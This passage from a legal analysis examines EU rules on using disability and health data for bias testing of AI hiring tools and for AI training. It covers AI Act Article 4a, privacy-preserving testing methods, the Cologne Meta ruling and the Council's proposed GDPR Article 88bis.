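**(a)** The user must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. An employer can use invented CVs to test whether its tool marks down CVs that mention disability awards, so it does not need to ask applicants about their health.

(b) The data need technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation. For example, a database could block any request from the recruitment dashboard for the disability field.

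**(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and recruiters should not be among them. The user must document access.

**(d) No access by other parties.** This condition is difficult to meet in hiring because the employer has the applicants' data, while the vendor knows the model. The employer can't simply send the vendor a file of disabled applicants to test the model on. It is unclear whether an outside auditor who acts only on the employer's instructions counts as another party.

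**(e) Deletion.** The user must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An employer that needs three years of applications to reach a usable sample would have to justify keeping health data for that long.

**(f) Written reasons.** The GDPR records of processing must include the reasons why the special-category data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough. A sample-size calculation belongs in these records. If 50 disclosures are too few to show whether the system is biased, it is hard to see how collecting them could be strictly necessary.

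### What the AI omnibus changed

Article 4a(2) now extends the exception to employers and others that use high-risk systems ("deployers"), and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to the recitals, bias can result from how a deployer uses a system. In hiring, an employer might introduce bias by setting the cut-off score too high or switching off the option of extra time.

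When the European Commission proposed the extension in November 2025, it wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with a simple necessity test. The EDPB and the EDPS responded in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* describes the extension as one of their central concerns. They supported it in principle, but according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, they wanted strict limits to prevent abuse. Mondaq reports that they asked for the exception to apply only where processing was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious.

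The EU's legislators accepted the first of these limits. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that they restored the "strict necessity" threshold. They didn't add a separate test of seriousness. Instead, for the newly included users, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Disability bias in a hiring tool easily meets this requirement, so the requirement will do little to restrain employers. Strict necessity and condition (a) will probably restrain them more.

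The omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One of these duties requires providers to examine their data for bias and take measures against it. Article 4a already applies, because the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Vendors are therefore allowed to test with disability data more than a year before they must look for bias. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty for the employer to test.

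A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 will generally fall under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. An employer should therefore write bias testing into any contract it signs next year. The vendor may not be able to supply everything, especially if it built the tool on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with an Italian bank, warn that such vendors can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance.

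### Ways to test with less disability data

Using software to guess who is disabled would be a poor workaround, because the guesses would themselves be health data and many would be wrong. The better options differ in who learns about an applicant's disability and in what bias each can detect.

| Method | Who learns that a real applicant is disabled | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
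|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary separate survey | A small monitoring team, or nobody if anonymous | Large gaps in selection rates | Small gaps, rare disabilities, people who don't answer |
| Trusted third party | The third party | Smaller gaps, if it pools several employers | Problems at a single employer |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody, if the parties don't collude | The same gaps as the survey it relies on | The same people and problems as that survey |
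| Synthetic CVs | Nobody | The model's reaction to a particular credential, gap or phrase | Problems outside the CV, and clues the tester didn't think of |
| Testing for barriers | Nobody, since paid testers take part | Steps that some people can't complete, or that measure the wrong thing | Patterns hidden in the scoring |

A survey works best if the employer sends it separately, after the hiring decision, and makes clear that answering is voluntary. The employer can ask in one anonymous form whether the person has a disability and whether they were shortlisted, so it never has to link the answer to an application. But the employer then can't check whether applicants with and without disabilities had similar qualifications. Rejected applicants may also be less willing to reply, so the results could hide a real gap or show one that doesn't exist.

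Binns and Kirkham suggest trusted intermediaries, supervised by public authorities, that hold disability data apart from commercial interests. Disabled people's organisations could help to run them. If 20 employers of this size used the same tool and had the same rates, the intermediary would have 1,000 disclosures instead of 50, and the interval for the eight-point gap would narrow to about 6 to 10 points. Condition (d) probably prevents employers from relying on Article 4a to hand over disability data they already hold. The intermediary could instead collect the data directly from applicants with their explicit consent, which is more credible because the intermediary isn't offering them a job. It would return only totals to the employers.

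Encrypted computation can produce those totals without anyone seeing the individual answers. In a simple version, an applicant's laptop turns "yes" into 1 and splits it into two numbers, say 812 and −811. The employer receives 812 and an equality body receives −811, and neither number alone reveals her answer. Each organisation adds up its numbers for everyone on the shortlist. The two totals add up to the number of disabled people selected, which is six in the earlier example. Real systems use much larger random numbers. The protection fails if the two organisations compare their numbers for one applicant, or if somebody asks for the total of a shortlist with one person on it. Encryption also doesn't change how little 50 disclosures can show about bias.

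Synthetic CVs avoid the sample-size problem because the tester can create as many matched pairs as she needs. Suppose the employer makes two versions of 500 invented CVs, identical except that one has a two-year gap in employment. The tool selects both versions of 90 CVs, only the version without the gap for 30, and only the version with the gap for ten. The selection rates are therefore 24% without the gap and 20% with it. That difference is half the size of the difference among the real applicants, but because the CVs are paired, the confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The employer has found a penalty for the gap without collecting any health data, but it still has to decide whether the gap is relevant to the job.

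Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested for gender and ethnic bias, not disability bias, by making 12 versions each of 2,484 CVs. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, but their job recommendations differed much less by gender. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic", not from the name, title and pronouns. Testers should therefore change only one thing between versions of a CV and measure the output that the employer will use. They should also submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how much the results vary by chance.

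Invented CVs can't show whether an online test works with a screen reader or whether a video system can follow dysarthric speech. To find those problems, the employer can pay disabled testers to go through the whole application process, and can ask whether each step measures something the job requires. If one tester can't reach the "submit" button, the employer has found a barrier without needing a control group. This approach also fits equality law well, because the duty to accommodate concerns individuals and, as Binns and Kirkham note of UK law, statistics can help to prove indirect discrimination but are not essential.

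But paid testers can't see how a model weighs their answers. Binns and Kirkham give the example of lenders whose models treated correct capitalisation as a sign of creditworthiness, which could penalise people with dyslexia for something unrelated to repaying a loan. A tester with dyslexia could complete a job application without difficulty and never learn that her capitalisation errors had lowered her score. The employer could find out by submitting the same invented application twice, once with the errors and once with them corrected.

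## The dispute over training AI on data that contain health information

Training a model often brings in health data that nobody wanted, unlike bias testing, which uses disability data collected on purpose. Suppose the vendor of a personnel system wants to train a model to draft support replies, using 200,000 tickets it has kept from the 300 employers it serves. Most of the tickets are about passwords and payslips, but in one, a payroll officer asked how to enter a named colleague's dialysis days as sick leave. If 2% of the tickets contain something similar, 4,000 of them hold health data.

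The vendor handles the tickets as its clients' processor, so it would need its own legal basis to train its own product on them.

### Legitimate interest under the law in force

Developers usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to train AI, rather than on consent, because they have no practical way to ask most of the people whose data they use. According to *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, EU and national authorities accept that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, but companies often find this basis hard to use.

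The EDPB set out the test in Opinion 28/2024. The developer must name an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Helping users through a chatbot can qualify, so drafting replies to support tickets probably can too. The developer must then show that it needs these personal data. The vendor would struggle to show this if it could remove the names first, or if 20,000 tickets would train the model nearly as well as 200,000.

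The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people in the data. The colleague on dialysis probably doesn't know that the ticket exists or that a software company might train on it. The vendor can strengthen its case with safeguards beyond what the GDPR requires, such as letting people object before training starts, without having to give a reason.

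Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, and the EDPB largely left health data out of the Opinion. Even if the vendor passes all three steps, it has no permission to use the 4,000 tickets. Under the Court of Justice's rule on mixed datasets, the ban could extend to the other 196,000 if the vendor collects all the tickets together and can't separate them.

On a strict reading, the GDPR's rules on health data make it very hard to train any large language model lawfully in the EU, because a large sample of the web will include people writing about their own and other people's illnesses. Developers argue that they don't look for such data, that they filter out what they can, and that no filter catches everything. Regulators have been reluctant to enforce the strict reading. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta, asked the company to pause its AI training plans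 in 2024 but did not stop it in 2025, after Meta improved its notices and objection form.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no less intrusive method that would work as well. It also considered that users could object or make their posts private.

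The court acknowledged that the posts would include special-category data. Users who had written publicly about their own health had manifestly made that information public, which is one of the Article 9 exceptions. That exception doesn't cover posts about someone else's illness. For the people described in those posts, the court held that the ban takes effect only once they ask Meta to remove the data. It took this idea from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines, which also gather sensitive pages without targeting them.

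A search engine can remove one link in seconds, but a developer may be unable to remove one post from a trained model, which weakens the comparison between them. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rule on mixed datasets. It was issued in summary proceedings, and courts elsewhere need not follow it.

It would help the vendor little in any case, because support tickets were never public and the colleague on dialysis can't ask for a ticket to be removed if she doesn't know it exists.

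### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

If the vendor trains on the tickets anyway, the consequences for later use depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB distinguishes three situations in Opinion 28/2024.

If the vendor runs the model itself, an authority has to judge case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If the vendor relies on legitimate interest for that use, the earlier breach counts against the vendor in the balancing test.

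An employer that runs a vendor's model is responsible for its own use of the model, including for checking how the vendor trained it. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the model poses greater risks to the people affected.

If the vendor has made the model genuinely anonymous, the unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The GDPR then applies only to the new personal data that people enter. This gives developers a good reason to anonymise their models, but it also means that a company could break the law when training a model and still supply its customers with a lawful product.

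Authorities can act against the training itself, whatever happens to the later use. They can restrict the processing, fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If milder measures are not enough, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model. An employer that has built its helpdesk around the model could lose access to the model at short notice, so the contract should specify who pays for a replacement.

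### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the data omnibus, which would amend the GDPR on these points. Its Article 88c would have allowed a controller to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI "where appropriate", unless the person's interests override the controller's or another law requires consent. Developers would have had to minimise the data and give people an unconditional right to object. They would also have had to "protect against non-disclosure" of data left in the model, where "disclosure" was obviously meant.

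A new Article 9(2)(k) would have added an exception for processing special-category data to develop and operate AI. The Commission also wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for a company that could not identify the person it describes.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported Article 88c provided that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. They were much more critical of the new definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports their view that a definition should state what personal data are, instead of what they are not. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that decision would determine how far the GDPR applies.

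The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the definition from its first compromise text. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second compromise, dated 15 April, also dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council held this position for about six months.

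The dispute was still not fully settled in June. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) had no article on AI, but a recital stated that AI development may serve a legitimate interest. The governments were due to approve the draft at the end of the month. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech industry association, reports that the item was removed from the agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time.

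Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and restored an AI article in its draft of 2 October. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain opposed it, wanting companies to keep justifying any use of real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the GDPR, and Germany pushed hardest for them.

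The Council agreed its mandate on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The AI clause is now Article 88bis.

| Text | Training on legitimate interest | Health data the developer did not seek | Pseudonymised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Exception for AI development and operation, with conditions | New definition of personal data |
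| Council draft, June 2026 | In a recital only | Exception for "incidental and residual" data | Old definition, new Article 29a |
| Council mandate, October 2026 | Article 88bis, with the ordinary right to object | Exception for incidental data | Old definition, new Article 25a |

The right to object seems to have become weaker. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person normally has to give reasons connected with their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. However, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the mandate applies this right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Workers could then object to tools like the adjustments tool, which they cannot do at present because the tool rests on a legal obligation.

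### How Germany voted

Reports conflict on whether Germany supported the mandate. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. In its statement *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, attributes the result to "the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses".

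Rudl is probably right about the vote. He names all three opponents and gives some of Germany's reasons, including the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Cornelißen adds that the German government thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly. None of these complaints is about training AI. Only weeks earlier, Germany had also tried to exempt "low-risk" organisations from the GDPR altogether. It could well have backed the AI clause but voted against the package. noyb would then be right about Germany's attitude to AI training but wrong about the vote. Estonia had opposed the AI clause itself, so the number of votes against the package is a poor measure of how many governments object to the clause.

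### The support tickets under the Council's rules

Article 88bis would strengthen the vendor's legal case for training on the 196,000 tickets without health data, but the vendor would still have to show that it needs the tickets and that its interest is not overridden. The rules on processors and compatible purposes would also still apply, so the employer with 2,000 staff could keep its tickets out of the training set by refusing permission in the contract.

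For the other 4,000 tickets, the vendor would need the exception for incidental health data. As Cornelißen describes the mandate, the training set may contain health data only as an unintended residue. A developer that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

Under the Council's June draft, the exception depended on whether the controller intended to process the data and needed them, and whether it had taken measures to avoid them, such as filtering at the point of collection. A vendor of personnel software can expect its tickets to mention sick leave, but it could still use the exception if it filtered them properly. If it wanted the model to answer questions about sick leave in particular, the health data would no longer be incidental. Nor would they be incidental in the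 employer's 600 accommodation requests, where information about people's difficulties is central.

Suppose the filter finds 90% of the 4,000 tickets, so the vendor deletes 3,600 and unknowingly trains the model on the other 400. A year later the model repeats the line about dialysis in a draft reply to another client. The vendor must remove the ticket and, if the model has memorised it, probably retrain. The June draft excused a developer from removal only if it was impossible or took "manifestly disproportionate effort". Retraining a small model on short texts is possible and does not take that much effort. The developer of a general language model could more easily claim this exception and block the output instead, because the model is more expensive to retrain, so the rule gives people less protection there.

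The duty to delete health data also arises only when the developer identifies them, so a careless developer would have less to delete than a careful one. The June draft tried to prevent this by requiring developers to document their measures and monitor whether they work.

According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised draft in the spring added another limit, that the exception should not cover data collected through prompts. The June draft had a similar recital about data that people give to an AI system in use. If the final law keeps this limit, the vendor could rely on the exception for a question emailed to its helpdesk but not for the same question typed into its support chatbot, even though the payroll officer may not know which of the two she is using.

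### Article 25a and coded tickets

The vendor might try to avoid the GDPR by replacing names with codes. Under Article 25a of the mandate, as Cornelißen explains it, pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in them. This largely follows the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. If the third party passes the data to someone who can identify those people, it is processing personal data. The GDPR always applies to processors.

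The vendor is a processor for the tickets, so the GDPR would still apply to it even if it pseudonymised them. Giving the pseudonymised tickets to its own AI team would not change this, because the team belongs to the same company and can look up the client accounts.

A separate developer that receives only coded tickets is in a better position, provided that the text itself does not identify anyone. A ticket that reads "Our only screen-reader user in Tallinn can't open her payslip" fails that condition even though it names no one. The developer also has to be careful about where it sends the data, because the June draft treated a transfer as processing of personal data whenever it "cannot be ruled out" that the recipient could identify someone. A client that received its own staff's tickets back could usually do so. Under the Commission's more lenient original definition, data would not have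 become personal for the developer merely because a later recipient might recognise the people in them.

The June draft would also extend Article 25, which now binds only controllers, to processors with respect to their own obligations under the GDPR. If this change stays in the final text, an authority could hold the vendor responsible, as well as the employer, for a ticket system that keeps every attachment by default.

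### The case for reform

The main argument for Article 88bis is legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the explicit recognition of legitimate interest as a gain, because doubt about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe. But it warns that other parts of the omnibus could bring the uncertainty back.

Legal uncertainty disadvantages cautious vendors, who may leave their tickets unused while less scrupulous competitors train on everything and wait for a complaint. The exception for incidental health data has a similar justification. If the law forbids training on any stray mention of illness, nobody who trains on large amounts of text can fully comply, and developers have little reason to build better filters. A rule they can follow may therefore protect people more than an absolute ban that authorities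 don't enforce.

Supporters of reform disliked the Council's earlier retreat. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that the Council had moved much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which don't bind courts as an article does. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. The October mandate addresses at least part of this criticism.

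The effect of an AI article is less clear. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that Article 88c would clarify the law without changing it much. The balancing test would remain difficult because people generally don't expect companies to train on their data, and the right to object is of little use once a model has been trained on that data.

### The objections

noyb reads the mandate very differently, as a rule that AI companies' interests automatically prevail. It calls this "digital expropriation" and points out that the clause would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and posts they wrote decades ago. It regards the safeguards as empty, because the articles that the Council cites already apply.

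The claim about automatic priority seems overstated. Cornelißen finds that the balancing test still applies because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis. But noyb has a point about how the clause would work in practice, since a court unsure how to weigh a chatbot against a worker's privacy might well take an article written for AI as a sign that it should favor the chatbot. noyb is also right that the mandate adds few new duties in return.

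The objection about technological neutrality is harder to answer. Suppose one vendor predicts which employees will resign by training a model on their login times, and another uses a fixed formula. The employees have the same reasons to object to both, but only the first vendor's method would have its own article in the GDPR.

Trade unions have a broader concern. The European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of the European trade union movement, concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights and could make misuse of data at work harder to uncover, as Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights as workers.

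The Commission would let a controller refuse such a request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A worker whose employer refused her request for captions arguably has such a purpose if she wants the emails about it for a discrimination claim. The Council's June draft replaced these words with a test of demonstrable abusive intent, which should protect her better. The October mandate would still make it easier to refuse excessive requests, but Cornelißen notes that the Council's announcement leaves open how much easier.

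This may matter more to disabled workers than Article 88bis, because a worker who can't find out what data her employer and its vendor hold about her will be unable to object to AI training on that data.

### What happens next

The European Parliament still has to agree its position before negotiations with the Council can begin. It is expected to do so in February 2027, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that national leaders set in March for agreement on all the pending omnibus laws.

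The two members leading the work disagree about its aim. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, and the conservative Aura Salla as calling for real deregulation. The two must work through more than 1,500 amendments. Their joint draft of June largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

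On 3 December 2026, Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the proposal was still going through the legislative process. A vendor that trains AI on its clients' tickets this winter is therefore subject to the current Article 9, which has no exception for the 4,000 tickets that mention somebody's health.
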